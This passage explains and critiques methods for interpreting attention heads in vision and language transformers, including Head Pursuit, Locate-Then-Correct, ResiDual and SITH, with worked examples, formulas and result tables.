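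*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) includes a larger human study of automatic head descriptions, but for text models. Elhelo and Geva used a head's weights to compute which words it promotes for a given input word. For each head, they gave GPT-4o a list of 30 input words, each with the five words the head promoted most, and asked it to describe the pattern or answer "Unclear". One head, for example, promoted "month" for "week" and "year" for "month".

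Five graduate students then checked the answers for 272 heads in two language models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its mistakes, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see, and it missed only about 5% of the patterns they could see. These rounded figures imply that GPT-4o found a pattern in between a third and two fifths of the heads where the students found none. When there was a real pattern, its descriptions were usually good, and the students rated fewer than 2% "poor".

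The exact rates may not carry over to vision transformers, because word pairs are a different kind of evidence from image descriptions. The error is still worrying for CLIP heads, because GPT-4o reported patterns that weren't there even with 30 examples per head and an explicit option to answer "Unclear". ChatGPT had only five image descriptions per head and had to find the label that best represented them.

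The three judges catch some of these inventions, as with "Professions", but they assess the label using the same five phrases ChatGPT saw, without seeing an image or the head's output. A stricter approach, which Feldhus and Kopf describe for neurons in text models, has a second language model predict from the description alone how strongly the neuron will respond to each word. In an early application to GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached a score of 0.8 out of 1. For vision models, *FaCT* (2025) proposes an image-based consistency score for learned concepts rather than attention heads. Unlike the Concept Consistency Score, it subtracts the score of a random concept. The equivalent for heads would be to have ChatGPT label five phrases drawn at random from the pool and see how often the judges accept the label.

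Even a specific label that fits every description can misdescribe the head, because the score doesn't test whether TextSpan's descriptions fit the head. In the earlier example, where "red" is missing from the pool, the judges could reasonably accept "winter clothing" as the label for a head that mostly tracks red. The score also doesn't account for how much variance the five descriptions explain.

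In the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, ChatGPT labelled both L11H6 and L10H10 "Locations", and both heads got a perfect score. Yeo and colleagues found on Waterbirds that L11H6 is a background head and L10H10 is an association head, so the shared label seems to hide an important difference.

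## Finding the heads behind a given concept or error

Someone who wants to know which heads make CLIP rely on backgrounds can name a target and have an algorithm score every head against it. The target can be a property, such as colour, or an error, such as mistaking a waterbird on land for a landbird. This is quicker than reading a description of every head, because the person can skip the heads that score low.

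This also removes the step in which ChatGPT invented labels like "Professions", because the person chooses the label before the search begins. But the result then depends heavily on how that person describes the target.

### Ranking heads with a list of words

A small change lets TextSpan find the heads behind a given concept. If its text pool contains only words for one property, the share of variance they explain in a head's output measures how much of that output concerns the property. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by this share.

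They designed the method for models that generate text. Such a model ends in an unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with that token's row. The rows can therefore do the job that CLIP's text vectors do in TextSpan. To find the heads for a property, Basile and colleagues proceed as follows:

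1. List words for the property, and keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to them.
2. Run a set of examples through the model and record each head's output, averaged over the tokens of the prompt or the patches of the image.
3. For a given head, take the dot product of every remaining row with every output, and pick the row whose dot products have the largest total size, ignoring signs.
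4. Rebuild the outputs as closely as possible from all the rows picked so far, and subtract the result from the outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on what is left, typically for 50 rounds.
6. Compute the fraction of the head's variance that the words have explained, and rank all heads by this fraction.

Steps 3 to 5 are simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. In symbols, if $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are what remains of the head's outputs on $n$ examples and $d_j$ is the row for word $j$, each round picks

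$$\arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \langle d_j, r_i \rangle \right| .$$

In the earlier worked example, "red" explained 80% of the variance in the head's output, so the head scores 80% for colours if the colour list contains only "red". It scores 20% for seasons if the season list contains only "winter".

TextSpan picks the phrase whose scores have the largest variance, which depends on their squares, whereas matching pursuit picks the phrase whose absolute scores have the largest sum. The absolute scores for "red" are 2, 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 4. Those for "scarlet scarf" are 1.6, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which sum to 4.4. With all three phrases in the pool, matching pursuit would therefore pick "scarlet scarf" first, although "red" explains more of the variance. The published algorithm also starts from the raw outputs, without subtracting their average as TextSpan does, so a vector that the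 head adds to every input can influence which words the algorithm picks.

Neither difference matters much for ranking heads with a short list. If the algorithm runs for more rounds than the list has words, it uses every word, so the score depends on which words are on the list and not on the order in which the algorithm picked them. A longer list can express more directions, so scores are comparable between heads on the same list, but not between lists of different lengths, even for the same head.

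The list can also mislead if it includes rare words, which a model's vocabulary splits into tokens, some as short as a single letter. When Basile and colleagues applied a list of sentiment words to Gemma3-12B, they had to drop every word that took more than one token. Otherwise the ranking favoured heads that specialise in writing individual letters rather than in sentiment.

### What happens when one edits the chosen heads

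To test the rankings, Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the top heads by −1. This is more drastic than removing the heads, because each one now pushes the model away from what it used to support, and the change also affects later layers. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads outside the top set, matching the number in each layer, and repeated the draw ten times. Matching the layers rules out depth as an explanation for any difference in effect, which the controls in *Pruning the Paradox* did not do. They also compared their ranking with a simpler one based on the logit lens, which scores each head by its average dot product with the words on the list.

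Their text experiments used the language model Mistral-7B. Flipping eight heads (0.8% of the total) chosen using a list of country names noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually. Flipping heads chosen with the logit lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for answering questions in general.

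The image experiments used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model that passes an image through a vision encoder and gives the patch vectors to a language model, which writes the answer. Basile and colleagues asked it to classify images by choosing from a list of class names, which they also used as the word list. The table shows how much of the original accuracy was left after they flipped 32 heads. The figures for random heads are medians.

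| Dataset | Content | Matching pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 12% | 14% | 99% |
| SVHN | House numbers | 17% | 24% | 102% |
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 3% | 7% | 88% |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 42% | 66% | 74% |
| RESISC45 | Aerial images | 46% | 48% | 93% |
| DTD | Textures | 58% | 102% | 96% |

The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones, although flipping random heads also reduced accuracy on EuroSAT by a quarter. The advantage over the logit lens is large for textures and small for digits. The effect varies more across datasets when fewer heads are flipped. Flipping eight heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 1% of its original value but left accuracy on textures unchanged.

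The overlap between datasets is better evidence that the heads have specific roles. The rankings for MNIST and SVHN share many heads, and flipping the heads chosen for either one also damaged traffic sign classification. Many traffic signs show numbers, though they look nothing like handwritten digits.

These experiments can't separate recognising a property from writing the word for it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the class name exactly, and the method selects heads whose outputs resemble the class names. A model that still recognised a seven but could no longer write "seven" would score as badly as one that no longer recognised it.

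For captions, by contrast, the edits target the words themselves. Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA to caption photographs and counted words for colours, sentiments and quantities. They flipped the outputs of 16 heads to suppress these words, or multiplied those outputs by 5 to encourage them. The table gives the number of target words and the caption quality relative to the unedited model. Quality is the CIDEr score, which compares a caption with captions written by people.

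| Target | Words after flipping | Quality after flipping | Words after amplifying | Quality after amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 98% | 497% | 90% |
| Quantities | 10% | 83% | 150% | 93% |

Flipping random heads slightly increased the number of target words. In one example, an edit removed only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". The quantity edit was less precise. It changed "Two men holding a large check" to "Man holding a check", which drops the size of the check as well as the number of men. Amplifying the quantity heads turned a caption about two women walking dogs into one about three people, so a caption with more quantity words is not necessarily more accurate.

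The ranking also works when the list is incomplete. Basile and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3.1, extract toxic words from Mistral's answers, and used those words to choose heads. Flipping 32 of these heads cut the number of toxic answers to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and to 49% on another. It also cut the number of toxic words that they had kept off the list, to 72% and 56%.

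All the edited heads belong to language models, including those in LLaVA, so the results are not direct evidence about heads in a vision encoder. The ranking would be easy to adapt, since CLIP's text vectors for a list of words could replace the rows of the unembedding matrix. The closest published evidence is in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, a thesis by Maiorca, who co-wrote *Head Pursuit*. The thesis applies the same matching pursuit to heads of an OpenCLIP ViT-L, using the full pool of image descriptions, and obtains coherent lists for seasons (L22H7), shades of grey (L22H11) and numbers (L23H10).

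The thesis finds these heads by measuring how similar the main directions of a head's output are on two datasets, which requires no word list. L22H11 stood out because it behaved very differently on ImageNet and on a set of greyscale drawings of the same classes. L23H1 stood out on both digit datasets, but testing on images of random noise showed that it was a false lead, because it responded to those too.

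### Reaching models that have no text encoder

Models such as DINOv2 have no text encoder or unembedding matrix, so Balasubramanian and colleagues map every contribution into CLIP's space before scoring it.

The first step is to find what each component contributes to the model's output. The formula for a standard vision transformer doesn't fit every design. Swin, for example, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between layers. A program called RepDecompose removes the need to derive a new formula for each model. It starts at the output and works backwards through the recorded computation. Where the model added two vectors, it follows both, and where the model applied a linear operation to a sum, it applies that operation to each term. It stops at nonlinear operations. The result is a list of vectors that add up to the output, one for each attention head or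 feed-forward block, with the earliest layers grouped together. DeiT, DINO and DINOv2 yield 65 components each, Swin 134 and MaxViT 156.

The second step, CompAlign, trains a linear map $f_i$ for each component so that the translated contributions add up to the vector that CLIP produces for the same image, or at least point in the same direction. With $c_i$ for the contributions and $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for CLIP's vector, the training minimises

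$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{T} f_i - I \rVert_F .$$

The first term measures disagreement with CLIP and requires only unlabelled images that both models can process. The second term penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others. Without it, training could change what a component appears to do. Suppose a head's output varies three times as much with shape as with texture. A map that stretched the texture direction tenfold would make the head look like a texture head. An orthogonal map can only rotate or reflect, so the ratio stays at three to one.

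Balasubramanian and colleagues derive this requirement from two conditions. The longer of two vectors must not become the shorter one when the same map is applied to both, or when a different map is applied to each. They prove that every map must then be an orthogonal map multiplied by a constant that all the maps share. The penalty enforces this only approximately.

The researchers checked the translation on DeiT, which has its own vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes because it was trained to classify them. They ran TextSpan on DeiT's components in the original space, with the class vectors as the pool, and kept the top ten classes for each component. Then they translated the components, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text vectors for the same class names, and counted exact matches. A single map for all components gave a match rate of 8%. Separate maps gave 15.5% without the penalty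 and 18.5% with it.

The best rate is far above chance (about 1%), and it does not count near misses between similar classes. Still, more than four in five descriptions changed in translation, so a list of descriptions for a DeiT head is considerably less reliable than one for a CLIP head, where no translation is necessary.

### Scoring a head for a feature

A score for a broad feature may survive translation better than exact class names do. To define a feature, Balasubramanian and colleagues write a few example phrases. Their list for location is "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh", and their list for colour has six colours. CLIP encodes the phrases, and a standard procedure turns the resulting vectors into perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, so that overlapping phrases don't count twice. The score of component $i$ is

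$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big( \langle f_i(c_i), b_j \rangle,\; \big\langle \textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m), b_j \big\rangle \Big) ,$$

where the correlation runs over the images of a dataset. A component scores high for location if its output and the model's whole output move together along the location directions.

Correlation ignores the size of a head's contribution, which is a serious limitation for editing the model. Suppose the whole output scores 8, 2, 6 and 4 along one direction on four images. A head that scores 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the whole output, although it supplies only a tenth of the total. A head that scores 5, 3, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 0.45, although its output varies far more and removing it would change the total more.

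The researchers checked this ranking against a second one. To produce the second ranking, they correlated each component's similarity to a phrase with CLIP's similarity to the same phrase across images, then averaged the correlations over the feature's phrases. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.68 for DeiT and 0.85 for MaxViT, with the other models in between. The rankings agreed most closely for location, with a correlation of 0.82 or higher in every model, while the correlation for shape fell to 0.51 in DINOv2.

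The same comparison can be made in reverse, by ranking features for a given component. Agreement was lower in four of the five models, and only 0.53 in DeiT. So the score seems better at finding heads for a feature than at identifying which feature a head encodes. But both rankings use the same translated contributions and the same phrases, so the test would miss any error the translation introduces.

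An experiment in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* suggests that much of a head's score is unrelated to the feature, because heads that resemble the model's overall output tend to score well for many features. Maiorca used class names as the phrases, kept the top 5% of heads in an OpenCLIP ViT-L, and set everything else to zero. The reduced model averaged 73% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% for random heads. But choosing heads by their correlation with the whole output, without any class names, gave 71%. The class names helped substantially only on the two digit datasets, where they raised accuracy from 74% to 84% and from 48% to 57%.

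Balasubramanian and colleagues partly correct for this when they look for heads specific to one feature. They rank components by the gap between the score for the target feature and the highest score for any other feature. If the target is location, a head that scores 0.8 for location and 0.7 for animals has a gap of 0.1, so it ranks below a head that scores 0.6 for location and 0.2 for animals, which has a gap of 0.4.

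Adding up the components with the largest gaps gives a representation of an image for that feature alone, which can be used to search for similar images. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components retrieved leopards, and the fabric components retrieved other glossy bags. This search used the original contributions, so the translation into CLIP's space didn't create the specialisation. The researchers adjusted the number of components for each image, however, so the examples may make the results look somewhat better than they are.

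Waterbirds provides a less selective test. In each of six models, the researchers mean-ablated the ten components most specific to location and not to birds. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the bird-and-background combination the model handles worst, rose in all six models, most in CLIP (from 50.7% to 74.4%) and least in DINOv2 (from 96.7% to 97.8%). CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 92.0% to 81.4%, as one would expect if it had lost a cue that used to help. These changes fit the location label, but the researchers report no ablation of random components for comparison.

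### Starting from the model's mistakes

A feature score finds heads that track the background, whether or not they cause errors. Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, starts from the errors. It uses only images whose background conflicts with the class, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A model can classify a waterbird over water correctly from either the bird or the background, so a correct prediction doesn't reveal which it used. When the waterbird is over land, the bird and the background point to different classes, and the prediction shows which had more influence.

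The method divides the contradictory images into those that CLIP classified wrongly and those it classified correctly. For each image, it computes every head's score for one class minus its score for the other, and selects the head with the largest difference. A head's share in a group is the fraction of the group's images for which it is selected, so the shares in each group add up to 1.

Heads with a larger share in the wrong group are candidates for causing the error, and heads with a larger share in the right group are candidates for encoding the class. To filter out noise, the difference must exceed a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of heads that get credit at least once in either group. With three such heads, the threshold is 1/3:

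| Head | Share in wrong group | Share in right group | Wrong minus right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Spurious |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | Carries the class |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither |

Head A determines most of the wrong predictions but few of the right ones, and 0.4 is above 1/3. Head B has the reverse pattern. Head C determines the prediction equally often in both groups, so it is excluded.

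The subtraction can exclude even an important head. In ViT-B/16, L11H5 contributes strongly to both wrong and right predictions, so the subtraction removes most of its share. The larger models are easier to analyse because their contributions are concentrated in fewer heads, with a single head accounting for as much as 59%. In ViT-L/14, the method selects only one spurious head and two class heads.

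The threshold is a heuristic that Yeo and colleagues did not tune. It falls as more heads receive credit, so with 20 credited heads, a difference of 0.05 would be enough. A head credited on a single image counts as much towards that total as one credited on hundreds. Taking only the top head on each side is the simplest alternative, but it worked less well in two of the three models.

Restricting the search to contradictory images was essential for ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues ran the procedure on all images, it mixed up spurious heads and class heads, and the later correction strengthened the wrong heads. In ViT-L/14, the procedure found the same heads with or without this restriction.

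### Which class the contribution should favour

A head's contribution is its score for one class minus its score for the other. For a misclassified image, the paper is unclear about which class comes first, and the order changes the result. The general description of the score puts the predicted class first, but the section on finding spurious heads puts the true class first.

Suppose CLIP classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. A background head favours "landbird" over "waterbird" by 3, and a head for bird features favours "waterbird" by 2. Measured towards the predicted class, their contributions are 3 and −2, so the background head ranks first. If they are measured towards the true class instead, the contributions become −3 and 2, and the bird-feature head ranks first even though it favoured the correct class.

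Under the second reading, heads with a large share in the wrong group would be the ones that resisted the error, so calling them spurious would make no sense. The first reading fits Yeo and colleagues' explanation that spurious heads weigh more when the model is wrong, and the table above also assumes it. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper's formulas has to choose between the two readings before computing any shares.

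### What people have to supply

Each of these searches needs some human input, but none requires anyone to read a list of descriptions. Head Pursuit needs a list of words, which a language model can help write, as in the toxicity experiment.

Computing the feature score requires a name for the feature and a handful of example phrases. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that they chose theirs arbitrarily, and the choice probably affects the scores. Their phrases for location include no indoor scenes, so a head that distinguishes kitchens from offices could easily get a low location score.

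Locate-Then-Correct has the most demanding requirement, because someone must label images by class and background, but it doesn't need many images. The Waterbirds validation set contains 240 contradictory images, and in some models fewer than 50 were enough to find the best heads. Yeo and colleagues also had CLIP predict the background labels itself, so that people only had to name the possible backgrounds. On a dataset of people at work, CLIP predicted gender, the attribute behind its errors there, with 99% accuracy. On Waterbirds, corrections based on predicted labels worked slightly better than those based on true labels in the two larger models, but clearly worse in ViT-B/16.

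Some evidence suggests that this kind of search finds the same heads a careful reader would. Yeo and colleagues compared the gender heads they found automatically with heads chosen by hand from TextSpan's lists. They ablated each set and measured gender skew in the retrieval of face photographs. The two sets gave identical skew in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which suggests that they contain the same heads. In ViT-H/14, the automatically chosen heads did slightly better.

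A reader can also conclude that no head encodes the property, but a ranking can't show this because the word list and the feature score always put some head first. A person then decides how many heads to keep, and Basile and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32. Scoring each head on random words as well would show whether the top score is unusual. Locate-Then-Correct can return no heads if no difference exceeds the threshold, but it finds the heads behind an error, and these need not encode the background itself, as with L10H10.

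All three methods also require someone to suspect the relevant concept first. A person who doesn't suspect that CLIP uses backgrounds won't write a list of places or label images by background, and will have to start from descriptions of the heads.

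## Finding separate concepts inside one head

The methods described so far give each head one label or one score, but a head can do several things. A head in ViT-L/14 writes into a space of 64 dimensions, and different directions in that space can carry different content. For example, L23H8 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 deals with colours. Its strongest output direction matches reds, the second purples, and the third blues. The label "colours" is correct but too broad for someone who wants CLIP to ignore only red, because removing the whole head would also remove purple and blue.

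Separate directions could also explain why some lists are mixed and hard to label. TextSpan's list for L22H9 includes food, an embrace and a futuristic display. No single label fits all three, but the head might have a clear direction for each. Researchers have looked for such directions in the outputs a head produces on a set of images and in the head's weights.

### Splitting a head's outputs

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) applies principal component analysis to each head's outputs on many images. The first component is the direction in which the outputs vary most, and each later component is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

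The outputs in the earlier worked example were (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their first component is the horizontal axis, which fits "red", and their second is the vertical axis, which fits "winter".

To find out how many directions real heads use, Basile and Maiorca's team ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five Large vision transformers, including CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and a model trained on labelled images. They then estimated the dimension of each head's outputs in two ways. The linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The nonlinear estimate uses the distances from each output to its nearest neighbours, so it can detect curved shapes. For example, a circle spans two linear dimensions, but a single number, the angle, can locate any point on it.

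The linear estimate rose steadily from the first layer to the last, while the nonlinear one rose in the first half of the network and then fell. The outputs of late heads therefore lie on more curved shapes, which a few straight directions can describe only roughly. The first component explained about 50% of the variance in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. Researchers usually name late heads, so a label that fits only the first component would typically miss about 90% of the variance in such a head.

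Basile and colleagues then tested how closely the first component matches TextSpan's description of the whole head. They used the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and Gandelsman and colleagues' pool of phrases. For each head, orthogonal matching pursuit picked five phrases to describe the first component, and the researchers compared these with TextSpan's top five. Their agreement score is

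$$Z = \frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} ,$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the two lists, $\mu$ is the average similarity between TextSpan's phrases and the whole pool, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The absolute value is an odd choice, because two unusually dissimilar lists would also get a high score.

For L22H8, the letters head, the score was almost 5, and the two lists were extremely similar. For L20H8, whose TextSpan descriptions are about scenery, the lists shared only a broad theme. The first component therefore captures the usual label for some heads but not others.

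Further components can reveal content that a head's label leaves out. Basile and colleagues call L23H2 an animal head, and TextSpan's list for it includes a penguin, dogs and cats. The phrases for its second component include "A wolf" and "Image with an ant", but also "A capacitor", "A spiky texture" and "A spirograph-like shape". This component seems to mix animals with spiky or finely lined shapes, so splitting the head did not give a single concept for each direction.

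The order of the components also depends on which outputs one analyses. L22H8 adds vectors to the patch tokens as well as to the class token, and when Basile and colleagues analysed the patch vectors, phrases about letters appeared only in the second component. The components also depend on the choice of images. In early layers, they were nearly identical on almost all the datasets tried, but their similarity to the ImageNet components decreased with depth.

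### Rescaling the components

If a head contains several concepts, a user should be able to strengthen one without strengthening the others. ResiDual does this by giving every component its own weight. For a head's output $x$, with average $\mu$ and a matrix $\Phi$ whose rows are the principal components, the new output is

$$\mathrm{RD}(x) = \Phi^{-1}\, \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, \Phi\, (x - \mu) .$$

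Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, measures how far the result extends along each component, multiplies each of these lengths by its weight in $\lambda$, and converts the weighted lengths back into an ordinary vector. In the worked example, setting $\lambda = (0, 1)$ changes the four outputs to (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). This removes the head's information about red and leaves its information about winter intact.

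This method doesn't require naming the components. Basile and colleagues computed them on ImageNet, then trained the weights on labelled images from each of ten classification datasets, leaving the model and its text vectors unchanged. The table shows average accuracy across the ten datasets, with the number of trained values for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. BLIP is another model trained on images and captions.

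| What training adjusts | Trained values | BLIP | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 59% | 69% | 70% |
| One weight per head | 384 | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| One weight per component of the final output | 768 | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| A full linear map of the final output | 590,000 | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| One weight per main component of each head | 13,200 | 86% | 90% | 91% |
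| One weight per component of each head and feed-forward block | 43,000 | 88% | 90% | 92% |

Weighting the components inside each head gave accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than weighting whole heads. This is good evidence that a head's directions differ in how useful they are for a task. The gain can't come only from having more trained values to fit the dataset, because the linear map had about 45 times as many values as the head components and did no better. Other sets of perpendicular directions might work about as well as the principal components. Repeating the training with random directions inside each head would test this.

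The advantage over the linear map was largest on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, where OpenCLIP reached 85% with weights on the heads' main components and 75% with the linear map. Basile and colleagues suggest that the final output lacks the features needed for this task. This could happen if two heads write along the same direction, one about the digit and the other about the background. A linear map can only scale the sum of their outputs, whereas ResiDual can strengthen one head's part and weaken the other's before the model adds them.

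The choice of images also seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Basile and colleagues computed the components on each target dataset instead of ImageNet, OpenCLIP's average accuracy stayed at 92% with all components and 91% with the heads' main components.

But ResiDual doesn't identify concepts by itself. For example, a large weight shows that a component helps recognize house numbers, but the component could encode digits, printed text or the contrast between a number and the wall behind it. Finding out which still requires a description of the component.

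### Splitting the weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, find a head's directions without running any images through the model. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), uses singular value decomposition to split the head's value-output matrix into simple parts. For a token $z$, it gives

$$W_{VO}\, z = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j \, \langle u_j, z \rangle \, v_j .$$

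Each part has an input direction $u_j$, an output direction $v_j$ and a strength $\sigma_j$, called the singular value. The head measures how far the token points along $u_j$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_j$, and writes that amount along $v_j$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. There are 64 parts, one for each dimension in which a head can write.

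The output directions $v_j$ affect the final image representation directly, so Gentile and colleagues focus on them. To describe a direction in words, they first apply CLIP's final layer normalisation and projection to it, which puts it in the space shared by images and text. CLIP's image and text vectors cluster in separate regions of that space, so the researchers subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from each word or phrase.

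This step slightly weakens the claim that the method is "data-free". According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, the average image vector comes from CC12M, a large collection of images and captions from the web. The directions come only from the weights, but their descriptions depend partly on that average.

The concept pool is ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual database of general knowledge. It has about 1.35 million entries, almost 400 times as many as Gandelsman and colleagues' pool, and they include many specific terms that a list of image descriptions would leave out, such as individual shades of red.

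### Describing a direction with several words

The simplest way to describe a direction is to find the nearest entry in the pool. This fails when the direction combines two concepts and the pool has no entry for the combination. Suppose a direction is (0.8, 0.6), "red" is (1, 0) and "apple" is (0, 1). The similarity is 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "apple", so the nearest match returns only "red". A weighted sum of both entries is exact:

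$$(0.8,\, 0.6) = 0.8 \times \text{red} + 0.6 \times \text{apple} .$$

SITH looks for a sum like this with only a few entries, typically five. It doesn't allow negative coefficients, because a description such as "red minus winter" would be hard to interpret. The search algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), works as follows:

1. Start with the whole direction as the part still to explain, called the residual.
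2. Score every entry in the pool and add the one with the highest score to the list.
3. Recompute the coefficients of all the chosen entries so that their sum is as close as possible to the direction, with no coefficient below zero.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list has the required length.

Plain matching pursuit scores an entry only by its dot product with the residual. Gentile and colleagues found that this often produces unrelated words, so COMP adds a bonus for entries that resemble those already on the list. If $r$ is the residual, $S$ is the set of entries chosen so far, and $g_i$ is the vector of candidate $i$, the score is

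$$\text{score}(i) = \langle r, g_i \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle .$$

The first term favours entries that explain what is missing. The second is the average similarity between the candidate and the chosen entries, multiplied by a user-set number $\lambda$ (unrelated to the weights in ResiDual). The second term is zero in the first round, when the list is empty. With $\lambda = 0$, COMP is the same as plain matching pursuit.

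To see how the bonus changes the result, add "crimson" to the pool, with the vector (0.995, −0.1). Its similarity to the direction is 0.74, so a list of the two nearest entries would be "red, crimson" and would leave out the apple. COMP also picks "red" first, which leaves the residual (0, 0.6). The second choice depends on $\lambda$:

| Candidate | Dot product with residual | Similarity to "red" | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.3 | Score with λ = 0.7 |
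|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "crimson" | −0.06 | 0.995 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the value Gentile and colleagues use for most of their examples, COMP still picks "apple". With $\lambda = 0.7$ it picks "crimson", which then gets a coefficient of zero because no positive amount of it improves the sum. The resulting list is coherent but describes only half of the direction.

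The table shows some of SITH's descriptions for OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. Directions are in order of strength.

| Direction | Some of its ConceptNet entries |
|---|---|
| L23H8, first | "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" |
| L22H7, first | "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" |
| L21H11, fourth | "ocean beach", "surf culture", "southern california" |
| L20H4, first | "two girls", "doublepack", "comedy duos", "two credit cards" |
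| L23H0, fourth | "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines", "stainless iron" |

The TextSpan list for head L20H4 could suggest either people or counting. The head's strongest direction clearly concerns pairs, including pairs of credit cards as well as people, which supports the counting interpretation. The other 63 directions could still encode something about people.

A single direction can also mix concepts, as in head L23H0. Gentile and colleagues describe this head as encoding materials, but they label its fourth direction "steel + drink". Its other strong directions match materials such as leather and paper. Singular value decomposition, like principal component analysis, returns perpendicular directions, but the concepts in a head need not be perpendicular. If two concepts overlap, at least one direction has to mix them or leave part of one out.

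### How well the descriptions fit

Gentile and colleagues evaluated the descriptions for fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a direction and the vector rebuilt from its description. For coherence, the language model GPT-5-mini rated how clearly the entries point to one theme, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared three ways of choosing the entries, with 5 to 50 entries per description.

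- Taking the nearest entries gave coherent lists but poor fidelity, which hardly improved with longer lists.
- Plain matching pursuit gave high fidelity, but the entries were often unrelated, even in lists of five.
- COMP gave lists that were coherent and still matched the direction closely.

The order was the same in each of the last four layers, and both measures improved towards the final layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. Earlier layers may encode simpler visual features that ConceptNet has few words for, and CLIP's final projection is designed for the last layer's output, so it may distort directions from earlier layers.

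COMP is almost certain to score higher on coherence than plain matching pursuit, because it favours entries with similar text vectors and the judge gives higher ratings to entries with similar meanings. In the "crimson" example, the incomplete list "red, crimson" would probably be rated more coherent than the correct list "red, apple". COMP also lost less fidelity than the nearest-match method while gaining this coherence, which is a more informative result. The coherence ratings come from a language model, so they also have the weaknesses already described for the Concept Consistency Score.

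Fidelity was far from perfect even with 50 entries. In a comparison of concept pools, it averaged below 0.7 over the last four layers for every pool and method. A cosine similarity of 0.7 means the description captures about half of the direction's squared length. Some of this loss is harmless, because token vectors in ViT-L/14 have 1,024 dimensions and the shared space has only 768, so part of each direction may never reach the final representation. Gentile and colleagues attribute the rest to "noisy" content that doesn't correspond to any human concept, but gaps in the pool could also lower fidelity.

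ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than three smaller pools, including Gandelsman and colleagues' phrases, whichever method chose the entries. Some improvement was expected, since a pool of over a million vectors is more likely to contain a close match by chance. Comparing ConceptNet with a pool of equally many random vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from its content.

To test whether the missing part matters, the researchers replaced every output direction in the last attention layer with its rebuilt version. Zero-shot accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet or on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. This is stronger evidence than the similar test of TextSpan, in which almost any 60 phrases could cover most of a head's 64 dimensions. Here, each description has to reproduce a particular direction. However, this test changed only one of the 24 attention layers, and the heads in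 the other layers could still supply most of the information needed to classify an image.

To check that the descriptions also match images, Gentile and colleagues retrieved the CC12M images whose class token, at that head's layer, pointed in the direction most similar to each one being described. GPT-5-mini then rated how well the images matched the description, from 0 (no relation) to 2 (an identifiable relation). SITH scored well in all four layers and best in the last.

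TextSpan scored lower in the same test, both with its own pool and with ConceptNet, so SITH's advantage doesn't come only from the larger pool. But a TextSpan list has to summarise a whole head, while a SITH list covers only one of its 64 directions, which is easier to match with a few images. The ratings were also generous, because the judge was instructed to be imaginative and to accept symbolic connections. Rating the same images against descriptions of randomly chosen directions would show the judge's baseline score.

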